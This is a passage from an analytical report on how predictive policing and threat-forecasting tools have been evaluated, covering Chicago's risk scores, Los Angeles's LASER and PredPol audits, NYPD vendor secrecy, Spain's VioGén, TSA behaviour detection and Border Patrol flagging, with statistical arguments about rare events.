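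Officers had little idea what to do with the list. Police headquarters sent it to district commanders and left them to choose the response. Some officers tried to tell everyone on it that they were listed, while others stopped listed people when they saw them on the street. The police never updated the list during the pilot, although a dispute can turn deadly within days. The list also didn't include the reason each person was at risk. Someone in a personal feud may need help to leave the neighbourhood, while a drug dealer in a territorial dispute may need a different response.

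Chicago nonetheless expanded the programme. A later version, used until the city closed the programme in 2019, scored people in two stages. By 2016 more than 280,000 residents had scores high enough to draw police attention, according to the R Street Institute.

### Forecasts that steer help

The economist Sara Heller and colleagues built a better forecast of the same harm. They trained a model on police records of almost 644,000 people in Chicago to predict who would be shot in the next 18 months. Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, 13% were shot, about 130 times the rate for the average resident. The researchers chose to predict who would be shot rather than who would be arrested because shooting victims usually enter the records whether or not police were watching.

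A precision of 13% would be far too low for a police raid but high enough for offering someone a job or a counsellor. Heller and colleagues calculated that a programme that halved the risk of being shot would justify spending up to $123,500 per person. They saw legal and ethical barriers to using the same forecasts for law enforcement.

Chicago has tested a programme of this kind, the Rapid Employment and Development Initiative (READI), which offered men at high risk of gun violence 18 months of paid work and cognitive behavioural therapy. A model chose some of the men, outreach workers recommended others, and the rest were referred as they left jail or prison. Heller and another group of researchers randomly assigned 2,456 men to either an offer of a place or a control group. About 55% of the men offered a place started the programme.

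The targeting identified men at high risk, with 11 shooting or homicide victimisations per 100 men in the control group over 20 months. The programme's effect is much less certain. The main measure, an index of three kinds of serious violence, showed no significant change. Arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 65%, but the p-value was 0.13 after adjustment for the number of outcomes tested. Among men recommended by outreach workers, such arrests fell by 79% and victimisations by 43%, and both results remained statistically significant after the adjustment. The researchers chose in advance to examine this group, which makes the finding more credible than Shreveport's 35%.

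The gains in that group were largest among men whom the model also rated as high-risk. Plausibly, the software was good at finding men in danger, and the outreach workers at finding those ready to accept help. An agency can use a forecast of harm to find where the need is greatest, but its programme may not do the most good there.

Other approaches have also reduced crime. The R Street Institute cites evaluations in five cities where police tailored their response to places picked by risk terrain modelling, a method that maps features such as bus stops and liquor stores. It also cites a review of about two dozen evaluations of focused deterrence, in which police warn a few high-risk people directly and offer them social services. Most of the evaluations in that review found less violence. But Saunders and colleagues note that police and community members, not software, picked the people in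 such programmes, and that nearly all the studies measured crime in the community without following those people. The focused deterrence studies are therefore better evidence for the response than for any forecast.

### Failures of the forecast and of the response

When a trial finds no effect, the forecast may have been poor, the response may have been weak, or there may have been too few crimes to show a difference. Each problem needs a different remedy, and researchers cannot tell which one occurred if they record only crime totals.

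A silent run before the trial tests the forecast separately from the policing and shows the maximum possible benefit. If the squares marked by software contain 5% of a city's crime and those marked by analysts contain 2%, then even perfect policing inside the squares could give the software an advantage of only three percentage points. A trial would need to record thousands of crimes to detect a difference of that size. A force that did this calculation first might decide to mark more squares, or not to run the trial.

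Records of what officers did can show whether the planned patrols took place. In Philadelphia, observers rode along on 101 shifts and noted the car's location every 15 minutes. In the property-crime phase, patrols reached at least half of their intended coverage for only about three and a half hours of each eight-hour shift. Officers left to process arrests, and sometimes a car broke down with no replacement. Residents also seem to have recognised some of the unmarked cars, so the plain-clothes patrols may have been less covert than intended.

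Ratcliffe and colleagues kept every shift in the analysis, including those when patrols did not follow instructions, an approach called intention to treat. It estimates the effect a force can expect if it adopts the policy with its usual cars and staff, rather than the effect if every patrol followed instructions. Both estimates are useful, but dropping the shifts when patrols did not follow instructions would undo the random assignment, because those shifts probably happen on busy days.

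The National Institute of Justice, which funded the Shreveport trial, recommends that both groups in later trials use the same tactics with the same effort, and that researchers check that they do. It also recommends that researchers check beforehand whether the forecast would send officers anywhere that the ordinary map would not. That check would probably have raised doubts in Shreveport before officers worked any overtime.

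A stronger design would vary both the forecast and the response in the same trial. One group of districts would send dedicated cars to the software's squares, and another would send them to squares from an ordinary crime map. Two more groups would receive the same maps without dedicated cars. Such a trial would show what the software adds, what the cars add and whether the effect of each depends on the other. It would have to cover far more crime than any trial so far, so several cities would need to take part.

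### Why attacks are too rare for a randomised trial

Rarity makes this much worse for threat forecasts. Suppose that 1 person in 100,000 in some population would carry out an attack during the study, and that a forecasting programme would halve that rate. The standard formula for the number of people needed in each arm, meaning each of the two groups in a trial, is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

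p₁ is the rate without the programme, 0.00001, and p₂ is the rate with it, 0.000005. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power. The squared term is about 7.85, the term in square brackets is about 0.000015, and the squared difference is 0.000000000025. The trial would need about 4.7 million people per arm, or 9.4 million in all.

| Reduction in attacks | People per arm | Attacks expected without the programme | Attacks expected with it |
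|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 4.7 million | 47 | 24 |
| One quarter | 22 million | 220 | 165 |
| One tenth | 149 million | 1,490 | 1,340 |

The two right-hand columns would be almost the same for any rare event. A trial needs a certain number of attacks, so the rarer attacks are, the more people it must include. Detecting a halving takes about 70 attacks across the two arms, and many countries do not have 70 terrorist attacks in a decade. A trial like this could never show that a programme prevents a tenth of attacks, though such a programme would be well worth having.

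The READI trial was feasible because its researchers started with men at very high risk. The same approach works in theory for threats. In the earlier chatbot example, about 7% of the users remaining after human review were planning an attack. If 7% of such a group would go on to attack and a programme halved that, about 630 people per arm would be enough. But a company would have to leave alone 630 people whom its own reviewers considered dangerous, and the trial would succeed only if about 44 of them attacked somebody, so no ethics board would or should approve it.

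Randomisation is still possible when the new tool is compared with another reasonable response. For example, a company could randomly assign borderline cases to a warning message or a temporary suspension, as long as staff handled credible threats in the normal way. Such a trial would measure which response works better, but not whether either is better than doing nothing.

### Substitutes for a randomised trial

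An agency that cannot deny a tool to any office can still test it through a staggered rollout, in which the order that offices get the tool is random. Suppose the agency has 20 regional offices and introduces the tool in five of them every three months. Until every office has it, the agency compares the offices using the tool with those still waiting. A nationwide change, such as a surge in threats after a war breaks out, affects both groups and so does not distort the result.

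A simple before-and-after study lacks that protection. In 2013 Atlanta tried PredPol in two police zones. Crime fell by 8% and 9% in those zones and rose in the others, and the R Street Institute reports that the department then expanded the software citywide. The other zones provide some comparison, but they don't rule out that crime in the pilot zones was already falling. Randomizing the order in which offices receive a tool would help with that problem, but there would still be few attacks to count, and an agency with only six offices would probably have too little data to detect an effect, as in Shreveport. Offices also share intelligence, so those still waiting for the tool may benefit early, which would make it look less useful than it is.

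If a company acts on every account that scores 80 or more, it can estimate the effect of its response by comparing accounts just above and just below 80, which should be much alike. A sudden change in later outcomes at 80 is probably an effect of the response. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Chicago's police could in principle have allowed such a study, since they listed the people with the highest scores and the next few hundred on the ranking were presumably similar.

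The design fails if staff can raise a score past the threshold because a case worries them, since the accounts just above it would then be more alarming than those just below. It also can't measure effects on people who score 99, who matter most. The company must be able to track outcomes equally well on both sides, which is difficult if it bans users above the threshold and can no longer observe them. Because the method uses only cases near the threshold, it needs several times as many cases as a randomised trial, so it is better suited to common misuse than to attacks.

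**Intermediate outcomes.** Evaluators can also count events that usually precede attacks and happen more often, such as written plans, attempts to buy weapons or reconnaissance visits. Using the Los Angeles design, they could randomly choose each day whether a review team works through a list ordered by software or one ordered by analysts. The number of confirmed plans found per hour of reading would be a fair comparison, and no credible threat would have to go unanswered as long as the team eventually read both lists.

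It is hard to choose an outcome that a response cannot produce by itself. Arrests are a poor choice. Chicago's list was associated with more arrests for shootings but not with fewer shootings. Saunders and colleagues describe a programme in Washington, DC, in the 1980s that arrested repeat offenders more often, but its evaluators did not examine whether crime fell. Bans and referrals have the same weakness, because a company can increase either by lowering its threshold. Finding a weapon or a written plan is better evidence, provided investigators searched equally hard in both groups.

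## Official inspections, vendor secrecy and disclosure rules

Every substitute for a randomised trial depends on records of whom a tool flagged, when, and what staff did next. Inspectors general can demand a police department's files, but journalists and academics usually cannot. Inspectors general in Los Angeles and Chicago did so and found that many of the records an evaluation needs had never been kept.

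### Los Angeles

In August 2018 the Los Angeles Police Commission, the civilian body that oversees the city's police, told its inspector general to review LASER and PredPol. His staff visited eight of the city's 21 police areas and examined the database of people on LASER's lists, the bulletins about them and the location records of patrol cars. His office published the results in March 2019 as *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies*.

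The department could supply only two documents on how to run the lists. Neither made clear what counted as a violent crime, a gang member or the "quality" police contact that earned a point, and one advised that "in many situations" stops of listed people should be legal. So each area improvised. Two of the eight areas ignored the point system. Five chose people on officers' recommendations, and three of those worked out the points afterwards to fill in the database. Of the 637 people in it, 112 had no points. The lists were meant for each area's most violent offenders, but 44% of the 255 people with itemised points had at most one arrest for a violent crime.

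The most damaging gap was that the database did not store the date when staff ticked a box to mark a person active or inactive. An evaluator who doesn't know when a forecast began cannot tell whether a shooting came before or after it.

The inspectors also could not tell what LASER had led officers to do. A third of the 2,250 updates in the database described arrests, but it was usually unclear whether the list had prompted the arrest or someone had merely noted it. Officers who went looking for listed people reported failing to find them about 70% of the time, and 79 entries seemed to use stock wording. The inspectors concluded that most listed people had little contact with the police. That may be right, but it relies on what officers chose to record, and they had entered nothing for nearly 30% of the people.

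The people on the active list were 53% Latino and 31% Black, close to the shares among people arrested for violent crime (49% and 34%). This similarity does not show whether the arrests were fair.

LASER also marked zones where gun crime clustered, and the department counted the hours that police cars spent inside them. Half of the 138,498 hours for 2018 came from cars that were out of service. Three areas had drawn a zone around a police building, and the cars parked there accounted for up to a third of the total. The department argued that even an empty patrol car deters crime, which is plausible on a shopping street but much less so in a police car park. Violent crime fell by 5% inside the zones and 4% outside them. The zones did better than their surroundings in seven of 13 areas, about what chance would produce.

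The department recorded PredPol hours in two ways, through codes that officers typed into their car computers and through GPS. The codes showed 3,877 hours for the year in the Devonshire area, compared with 901 from GPS, and 9 hours in Harbor, compared with 373 from GPS. The inspectors therefore abandoned any closer comparison of patrol time with crime. GPS records for January 2019 showed that 74% of visits to a marked square lasted less than a minute, so most were probably cars driving past. The errors also matter for the older estimate that PredPol patrols cut crime by 7.4%, because it relies on minutes spent in the squares, and the department had only the officers' own entries before its cars had GPS.

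The one favourable evaluation of LASER came from Justice & Security Strategies, the research firm that had helped to design it and received about $413,000 of the $900,000 spent on it. The firm reported that homicides in Newton, the pilot area, fell from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012, while serious violent crime did not fall significantly in 18 other areas. One year's results in one area cannot show whether LASER or some other change there caused the drop, though a drop of that size is unlikely to be pure chance. The inspectors knew of no further study, although the department had since extended LASER to 15 more areas. Newton later gave the inspectors four bulletins and said that none had reached its officers.

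The department suspended the lists in August 2018, but the public did not find out until the following March, according to the Los Angeles Times in *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019). In April 2019 the department closed the rest of LASER. A spokesman called the data "inconsistent". The police chief maintained that the programmes had led to the lowest crime rates in years, a claim nobody could prove or disprove with such records.

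The department kept PredPol for another year, then dropped it in April 2020. The chief cited the pandemic's effect on the budget, BuzzFeed News reported. The inspectors had noted a year earlier that the company was supplying the software free, so cost is a puzzling reason unless that had changed. One of the department's reforms may have made evaluation harder. The Independent Institute, a think tank critical of the programmes, wrote in *Cities Should Look At Los Angeles' History of Big Data Policing* that officers would stop logging the time they spent in hot spots.

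### Chicago

The *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) covers the last two of six versions of the city's risk model. The Chicago Office of Inspector General analysed scores and arrest reports, read orders and training material, and interviewed the police, RAND and the lead researcher at the Illinois Institute of Technology, which built the model.

The police did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. Each score estimated a person's chance of shooting someone or being shot over the next 18 months, so the forecasts expired in about February 2018, but officers could still consult them for another 11 months. Anyone first arrested after August 2016 had no score, and people who had since stayed out of trouble kept their old scores.

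The model also covered the wrong population. It scored everyone arrested in the previous four years, almost 400,000 people by 2018, and an arrest for speeding could be enough. It did not score shooting victims who had never been arrested, because the police gave identification numbers only to people they arrested. An evaluator who measured sensitivity using only this database would not count those victims as missed.

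Nobody evaluated versions 2 to 5, although a federal grant included money to test the fifth. When RAND published its study of the first version, the department correctly announced that it was already using the fifth. But a department that replaces its model faster than researchers can study it will always be using an untested one. The department's own staff could not keep up with the changes either. The only training material for commanders described version 3, including a factor that had been removed by version 5. One commander guessed that about 95% of people with scores were gang members or associates, but the database listed 16% as confirmed members.

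Every officer could see the scores, and the department did not monitor who used them or why. The county sheriff also had access under a 2015 agreement, and scores reached prosecutors and the mayor's office, although senior staff told the inspectors that no outside agency had access. A researcher trying to measure the effect of a high score would have had no way to find out what had been done to the people who received one.

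The department told the inspectors in August 2019 that it would close the programme, and it did so on November 1, a month after the federal grant ended and before the advisory came out. As of August, the institute still had not given the department the model, so the department could not have continued the programme on its own.

### New York's trial of three vendors

More buyers should hold contests like the one the New York police ran in spring 2016. Three competitors, including PredPol and Azavea, the maker of HunchLab, had to predict crime in five 300-by-300-foot squares for every precinct, shift and type of crime. Analysts planned to count correct forecasts, false alarms and missed crimes.

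PredPol objected to using the department's grid instead of its own, saying that some squares had practically no chance of a crime. The department refused to change the rules because it wanted to judge all vendors equally. PredPol withdrew about three weeks into the trial, saying the work was no longer a "strategic fit". Its complaint about the grid had some merit, though rotating the grid made little difference to the scores in the Portland contest.

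All this is public because the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, sued for the records and arranged them in its *NYPD Predictive Policing Timeline* (2021). The center requested the records in June 2016, eight days after the software trial ended, and the police rejected the request in full. It sued that December, won most of what it wanted a year later, and received the last of about 2,600 pages in April 2019. By then the department had long since built its own software instead of buying any of the three products.

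The records are also incomplete. The Brennan Center says the department does not save the predictions its software generates or log who creates or views them. Some forecasts survived, since the released files contain many output maps, but a court cannot order the release of forecasts that nobody kept.

KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims* reports that the Chicago Sun-Times also fought a long lawsuit to get one version of Chicago's list, and found people on it who had never been charged with a violent crime or illegal gun possession.

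### Spain and Pasco County

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate how likely a man is to attack his partner or former partner again. An officer goes through a questionnaire with the woman, and software turns the answers into a risk level that guides how much protection she gets. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, approached the interior ministry in 2018, got a meeting only with the help of a member of Congress, and offered to audit the system confidentially and for free. The ministry never accepted. In 2021, Eticas went ahead with an audit without access to the system, working with a foundation for survivors of domestic violence, and published *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022).

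Eticas's interviews provide information that official statistics leave out. In a summary, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, Eticas says that 80% of the women it interviewed reported problems and only 35% knew their own risk score. But it reached the women through a survivors' organisation, so they are not a random sample, and the interviews cannot show how often the scores were wrong.

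The best-known figure in the Eticas audit, taken from a 2014 study, is that officers leave 95% of scores unchanged. Eticas takes this to mean that officers rely on the software instead of their own judgment, but they would also leave most scores unchanged if the software were usually right. Testing these explanations would require comparing how often violence followed when officers changed the score and when they did not. The ministry holds that data and has rarely let academics see it, according to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*.

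*An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (The Star, 2024) describes one woman's death and reports a claim by Juan José López Ossorio, a ministry psychologist who helped create VioGén, that Spain would have more killings without it. The death is not good evidence that VioGén fails, because even an accurate forecast will put some women who are later killed in the lower risk levels. López Ossorio's claim is not good evidence that it works, because that would take a comparison with similar women whom police protected without the software. Spain in English (2025) reported that VioGén was overhauled in January 2025, so the older findings describe an earlier version.

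In Pasco County, outsiders had a sheriff's manual and the families' accounts. Spitler's *Fighting Pre-Crime?* retells the case of a boy whom the programme identified as a threat using school records and other data, although he had committed no serious offence. His family eventually moved away to escape deputies' visits, which sometimes came several times a day. The sheriff's office cited falling property crime as a sign of success, but the Tampa Bay Times, which exposed the programme in 2020, found a similar fall in nearby jurisdictions. Although crude, this comparison undercut the claim and required nothing from the sheriff's office.

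### Testing the reasons for secrecy

A judge required the New York police to explain their secrecy. One official swore that vendors expected the police to keep the trial results of their products confidential, that competition was fierce, and that small differences in performance could decide a sale. In *Brennan Ctr. for Justice v New York City Police Dept* (2017), Judge Barbara Jaffe responded that he had offered no facts about trade secrets and that a signed non-disclosure agreement does not prove that disclosure would cause harm. If anything, trial results should be published because they might sway buyers.

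The department also argued that publishing results would deter vendors from future trials. Jaffe called this speculative, and the evidence is against it. The Justice Department's 2017 forecasting contest named its winners, and a PredPol employee was on one of the winning teams.

A more serious worry was that anyone with the software's weights or code could predict where officers would go. The Brennan Center responded by dropping its request for the code and asking for old inputs and outputs. Jaffe ordered the release of forecasts up to six months before her ruling, but refused the inputs because the request for them came too late. She noted that the department had no expert evidence for its claim that releasing old forecasts would endanger its computer systems. She wanted to read the summary of the vendors' trial herself before deciding whether it was an internal draft that the police could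 withhold. According to the Brennan Center, the court rejected the department's remaining exemption claims in July 2018.

Delaying publication works well for crime maps. It would work less well for a threat-forecasting tool, because attackers may still benefit from knowing its warning signs a year later. A false positive rate would not help an attacker, but a breakdown by type of plot might, if it showed that the tool misses most plots of one kind. An agency could therefore publish the overall figures and give the breakdown to an inspector. The inspector can also check any list of suspected future attackers, which nobody should publish.

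Secrecy also leaves the research to insiders. Eticas observed that most studies of VioGén come from people who helped develop it. PredPol's founders ran the trial that established its reputation, and the people who evaluated LASER had also designed it. Insiders can do sound work, and the PredPol trial was better designed than most independent studies. But when insiders make a debatable choice, such as comparing patrols with no patrols, nobody else can rerun the analysis with a different choice.

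### Four levels of access

What an outsider can learn depends on what the agency or vendor hands over.

| Access | What an evaluator can find out | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the tool | Whether a change of name, language or wording changes the result, and whether the model has changed since last month | How often the tool is right about real cases |
| Logs of its forecasts | How many people or places it flags, who they are, how long flags last and how often staff overrule them | Whether the forecasts came true |
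| Outcome data, matched to the logs | Precision, and whether a simple baseline would have done as well | Missed cases that never came to light, and harms that a response prevented |
| The model and its training data | Why the tool makes its errors, including leakage and reliance on discovered incidents | Whether acting on the forecasts reduces harm |

Querying a tool is an easy and underrated way to test it. An evaluator who submits the same 200 invented cases every month will notice an unannounced model change as soon as the answers shift. If Eticas had been able to query the tool it audited, it could have changed one questionnaire answer at a time to see what moved a woman's score. The vendor of a threat-forecasting tool would have to limit queries to trusted testers, since an attacker could use them to practice evading it.

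The fourth level is often the least necessary for judging accuracy, although it gets the most attention in arguments about "black boxes". LASER's formula fitted on a page and anybody could understand it, yet the inspectors couldn't say whether the programme worked. The Markup measured Geolitica's accuracy in Plainfield without seeing its code. An evaluator who can get only one thing from a vendor should ask for the logs, if outcome data is available elsewhere.

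Even evaluators with full access need a fair comparison group and reliable records of the response. Los Angeles had outcome data and thousands of hours of patrol logs, but some of those hours were recorded while the cars were parked.

### What a contract can require

An agency has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract, so it could insist then on its own dated copy of every forecast, labeled with the model's version number. The Markup got its PredPol forecasts only because of an unprotected server. A department that relied on the vendor's website for its logs would have had nothing to examine once the company closed.

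The vendor should have to announce model changes and keep the old version running for a while, so that evaluators can test both on the same cases. Chicago would have needed this to learn whether version 5 was better than the version RAND had studied. The agency also needs the right to publish test results, which New York's police had promised not to publish. If the vendor leaves, the agency needs a copy of the model, which Chicago's police never got.

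Agencies have reason to be somewhat wary of free trials. New York required its vendors to take part at no cost, and one refused to add weekly forecasts because that would double its work. An agency that pays for a test can demand a longer, harder one and hire an evaluator with no stake in the result.

Contract terms do not help when a company runs the tool itself on its own users. AI developers are not subject to freedom of information laws, so each company decides what to include in a document like OpenAI's promised safety report.

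### Laws and disclosure rules

American constitutional law does little to force evaluation of forecasting tools. At the National Academies workshop, the law professor Elizabeth Joh said that an officer needs "reasonable suspicion" to stop someone, and that courts let officers base it on many kinds of information without putting a number on it. Forecasts will probably become part of that information. Joh also said that regulators weigh a drug's risks and benefits before it goes on sale, while police technology generally gets no such review. Another speaker, Renée Cummings, suggested creating an agency for AI like the Food and Drug Administration.

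In March 2024, the White House budget office told federal agencies to test rights-affecting AI under realistic conditions and weigh its costs and benefits. Thomas pointed out that this policy did not cover state and local police, who do most American policing. The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025 with a memorandum on "high-impact" AI. The memorandum kept requirements for testing before use, impact assessments and continued monitoring, let agencies grant waivers, and gave them a year to comply.

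Under the 2025 memorandum, a system counts as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. LASER's bulletins warned officers that a listing was not legal grounds for a stop. A federal agency with a similar list and warning could argue that its scores were never a principal basis for a decision. The memorandum also doesn't cover national security systems. The Biden administration issued separate rules for those in October 2024, which required risk assessments and testing for high-impact uses but gave the public no right to see the results.

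The European Union's AI Act prohibits forecasting that a person will commit a crime only when the forecast rests solely on profiling or personality traits. It allows tools that support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. Chicago's scores, which came from a person's age and police record, might fall under the ban, depending on how much weight a court gave the officer's role. VioGen would probably be lawful, because it starts from a woman's report of violence. If officers accept 95% of its scores, though, human assessment may provide little protection.

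Police tools that the ban doesn't cover can still count as "high-risk" under the Act, which brings duties to test, document and log them. Those duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027. Agencies must register such tools in a non-public section of an EU database. The Act exempts national security uses, so an intelligence service can score people in ways that would be illegal for a police force.

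Britain requires central government departments to publish records of algorithms that affect the public, with exemptions for national security, but police forces can choose whether to publish them. West Midlands Police put its ethics committee's papers online, so outsiders could read about the flaw in its violence forecast.

Some American cities have gone further than any national government. According to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*, Oakland's council voted unanimously in January 2021 to ban predictive policing, as Santa Cruz had already done. New York City instead passed a law in 2020 that makes its police publish a policy for each surveillance technology they use. The policy explains what the tool is for but need not include how often it is right. San Jose, California, has adopted principles for the use of AI in all its departments, including the police. In *AI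 In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind*, Watford (2026) reported in June that state legislatures and police departments elsewhere were still writing rules while police use of AI kept growing.

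## The track record of security agencies' threat forecasts

Most disclosure rules for police software exempt national security, so outsiders have tested few of security agencies' forecasts. In those tests, forecasts about people either did about as well as chance or involved too few real cases for anyone to judge them. Forecasts about events, such as cyberattacks and wars, have had much better tests.

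### Reading passengers' behaviour

The largest review covered an airport passenger screening programme called Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT). The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs security at American airports, trained officers to watch queues for signs of stress, fear or deception. Officers added points for each sign, much as LASER did for arrests and stops, and referred passengers with high totals for extra screening or to the police. TSA began deploying SPOT in fiscal year 2007 and had spent about $900 million on it by late 2013.

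The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, then examined whether the signs reveal anything. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) drew on four meta-analyses, which together pooled the results of more than 400 studies from the previous 60 years. People who judged from behaviour whether someone was lying were right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

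A 2006 meta-analysis by the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo breaks down the same 54% accuracy rate. People recognised 47% of lies and mistook 39% of true statements for lies. When someone is judged to be lying, the odds that they are lying therefore rise by a factor of only 47 ÷ 39, or about 1.2. The imaginary chatbot classifier in the second section raised the odds by a factor of 990, and nearly everyone it flagged was still harmless.

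Even if a passenger with a bomb is more nervous than a student telling a harmless lie in a laboratory, as TSA's defenders could argue, that may not help officers identify the passenger. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, examined behaviour detection for the Defense Department in 2008. It found no compelling evidence that observers can detect fear or nervousness at a distance in real operations, and no scientific evidence that such signs reveal a person's intentions. Many innocent people are also nervous in airports, especially when an officer questions them.

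A 2011 validation study by the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent, was more favourable. It reported that SPOT was about nine times as likely as random selection to find a "high-risk" passenger, meaning someone whom police arrested or who carried a forbidden item or false documents. The study therefore measured how well officers found ordinary offenders. GAO also found weaknesses in the method. Officers knew which passengers they had chosen at random and which for their behaviour, so they may have searched the second group more thoroughly.

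Referral rates at different airports ranged from none to 26 for every 160 hours an officer worked. Passengers probably don't differ that much between airports, so officers were probably applying the same list of signs differently.

In a 2010 review, GAO had looked for missed cases and found that at least 16 people allegedly involved in terrorist plots had passed through airports with SPOT officers, on at least 23 occasions. GAO suggested studying airport video of such people to see whether they had shown any of the signs officers looked for. Even 16 cases would have given a rough estimate of sensitivity, which the 2011 study could not provide.

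The Department of Homeland Security rejected GAO's 2013 recommendation to limit funding for behaviour detection until TSA had evidence that it worked, and disputed GAO's analysis. In 2017 GAO reviewed TSA's revised list of 36 behavioural signs and found no valid evidence for 28 of them. By then TSA was ending behaviour detection as a separate job and moving the officers to ordinary checkpoints.

### Searching databases for terrorists

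In its 2008 report *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists*, the National Research Council had doubted both behaviour detection and data mining. Its committee found good evidence linking physical signs to simple states such as arousal, weak evidence linking them to deception, and none linking them to terrorist intent.

The committee considered automated identification of terrorists through data mining "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal". It expected even well-managed programmes to produce many false positives, so a match should only prompt people to look further. Jonas and Harper had made largely the same base-rate argument two years earlier. The committee did not test a working system. Much better software now exists, but it still has very few known attackers to learn from.

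The committee's advice on evaluation has held up better than its verdict. It said an agency should state a programme's purpose, show that the programme has a sound experimental basis, and submit it to independent review before use and regularly afterwards. Agencies have since published almost nothing of this kind.

### Assessing convicted extremists

Prison and probation services make forecasts about far fewer people and know much more about each of them. Two of their best-known instruments are the VERA-2R (Violent Extremism Risk Assessment), used in several countries including Australia, and the ERG22+ (Extremism Risk Guidance), developed for prisons and probation in England and Wales. A trained assessor reads the person's file, usually interviews them, and works through a fixed list of factors. The ERG22+ has 22 factors under three headings: engagement with an extremist cause, intent to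 cause harm, and capability. The plus sign means the assessor may add others. With both instruments, the assessor weighs the factors and writes a judgment rather than adding up points.

Published research on the ERG22+ has mostly examined whether assessors agree and whether the factors group together as the designers intended. Beverly Powis and colleagues, for example, analysed assessments of 171 convicted extremists. Such research is necessary because a judgment that depends on who makes it can't be a good forecast, but agreement doesn't make a forecast accurate.

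The VERA-2R has faced a harsher review. In 2020, Emily Corner and Helen Taylor of the Australian National University examined it for the Australian government and concluded that the evidence for its factors was too thin to expect it to predict better than chance. Their review gives strong reason to doubt the instrument, but it did not measure accuracy, because they examined the instrument's basis and did not follow released prisoners. Australian courts can keep people convicted of terrorism in prison after their sentences end, and experts had used the VERA-2R in such cases.

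No one has followed enough released prisoners to measure how well either instrument predicts terrorism, because few people are released after terrorism convictions and few of those are convicted of terrorism again. According to Britain's Ministry of Justice, between 2013 and 2019 prisons released 196 people convicted of terrorism offences, and by January 2020 courts had convicted six of them of another.

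Suppose assessors had rated 40 of the 196 as high-risk, and that group had included four of the six reoffenders. That would be better than chance, since a random group of 40 would include about one of the six. But the 95% confidence interval for the 67% sensitivity would run from about 22% to 96%. Rating one of the six differently would change the estimate by 17 percentage points. To measure a sensitivity of about 70% to within ten points either way, evaluators would need about 80 reoffenders. At a 3% reoffending rate and 28 releases a year, that would take roughly 95 years.

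The count of convictions is also too low. Usman Khan, released in December 2018, killed two people near London Bridge in November 2019. Police shot him dead, so he could not be convicted and would not be among the six. Supervision distorts the figures too, because probation officers watch high-risk people most closely and may send them back to prison for breaking a licence condition before they can do anything worse. The figures then don't show what those people would have done if they had stayed free.

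One way around the shortage is to compare past attackers with other people the authorities investigated. This provides more cases, but notes investigators added after an attack cause the leakage described earlier, and assessors who know that a man carried out an attack may read his file differently. Even without these problems, a few dozen attackers from different movements and decades would be a weak basis for predicting the next one.

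### Border Patrol's traffic stops

*Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025) described a US Border Patrol network of cameras that reads licence plates across the United States, including far from the border. An algorithm flags vehicles based on their origin, destination and route. Agents tip off local police, who find a traffic violation as a reason to stop the car and usually don't tell the driver about the tip.

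404 Media's *A Secretive DHS 'Predictive Policing' Unit is Analyzing Americans' Financial Habits* (2026) revealed in September 2026 that the units mentioned earlier that use financial records are called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams. The evidence came from a criminal case in Montana, where a state trooper had stopped a man that May over an obstructed number plate. A Border Patrol analyst had already told the state police that the man's financial activity followed patterns "commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity", according to a document that Techdirt quoted. *The Highway Tip Sheet* (Uncovered Investigates, 2026) reported that he was carrying cannabis products connected with his work at a licensed Californian farm. Prosecutors charged him with driving under the influence and later, it seems, with a drug felony.

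The agency has published no measure of success. Citing operational security, it refused to discuss its methods, data sources or targeting criteria with 404 Media. EPIC complained in October, in *CBP’s Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data*, that the agency would not even say how it had obtained the records. The agency could keep its criteria secret and still publish how many drivers it flags in a year, and how many of those drivers police stop, search and find with contraband.

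The published figures are anecdotes, and they conflict. A former agent in California told Tau and Burke that the licence-plate programme found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns to look for. A former official elsewhere knew of no successful seizure that rested on plate patterns alone. A Texas deputy searched a businessman's car at Border Patrol's request, found nothing, and said this happens "nine times out of 10". These accounts may differ in sector, in who chose the cars and in what counted as success, so averaging them would be pointless.

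Even a carefully compiled contraband rate would be biased. Contraband found in a search is a discovered incident, and officers search only some of the cars they stop. Suppose the algorithm flags 1,000 cars. Police stop 200, search the 50 whose drivers seem most nervous, and find drugs in ten. The agency could report a 20% success rate, but that rate partly reflects the officers' judgment, and nobody knows what was in the other 950 cars. Police who have received a tip also tend to search for longer, so they find things in flagged cars that they would have missed in others.

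The count also depends on what officers call contraband. In February 2025, police in Kingsville, Texas, stopped a delivery driver at Border Patrol's request. They found no contraband but arrested him for carrying thousands of dollars in cash, which his employer said came from customers. The stop would probably have counted as a success at the time, but prosecutors brought no charges. His employer spent about $20,000 on legal fees, a cost of false positives that contraband rates leave out.

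The agency and its partners should already hold the data for a fairer test. They could log every flag, including those that nobody acted on, and compare flagged cars with cars that the same officers searched for other reasons. Better still, the agency could run the algorithm without sending tips to officers, and later check how it had rated the cars that ordinary patrols searched. This would still miss the cars that nobody searches.

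### Forecasting attacks on software

The most useful public forecast in computer security is the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which predicts what software flaws attackers will use rather than who will attack. Researchers and vendors publish tens of thousands of flaws a year, each with an identifier called a CVE number, and no organisation can fix them all at once. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, publishes the scores free of charge, and the company Empirical Security builds the model.

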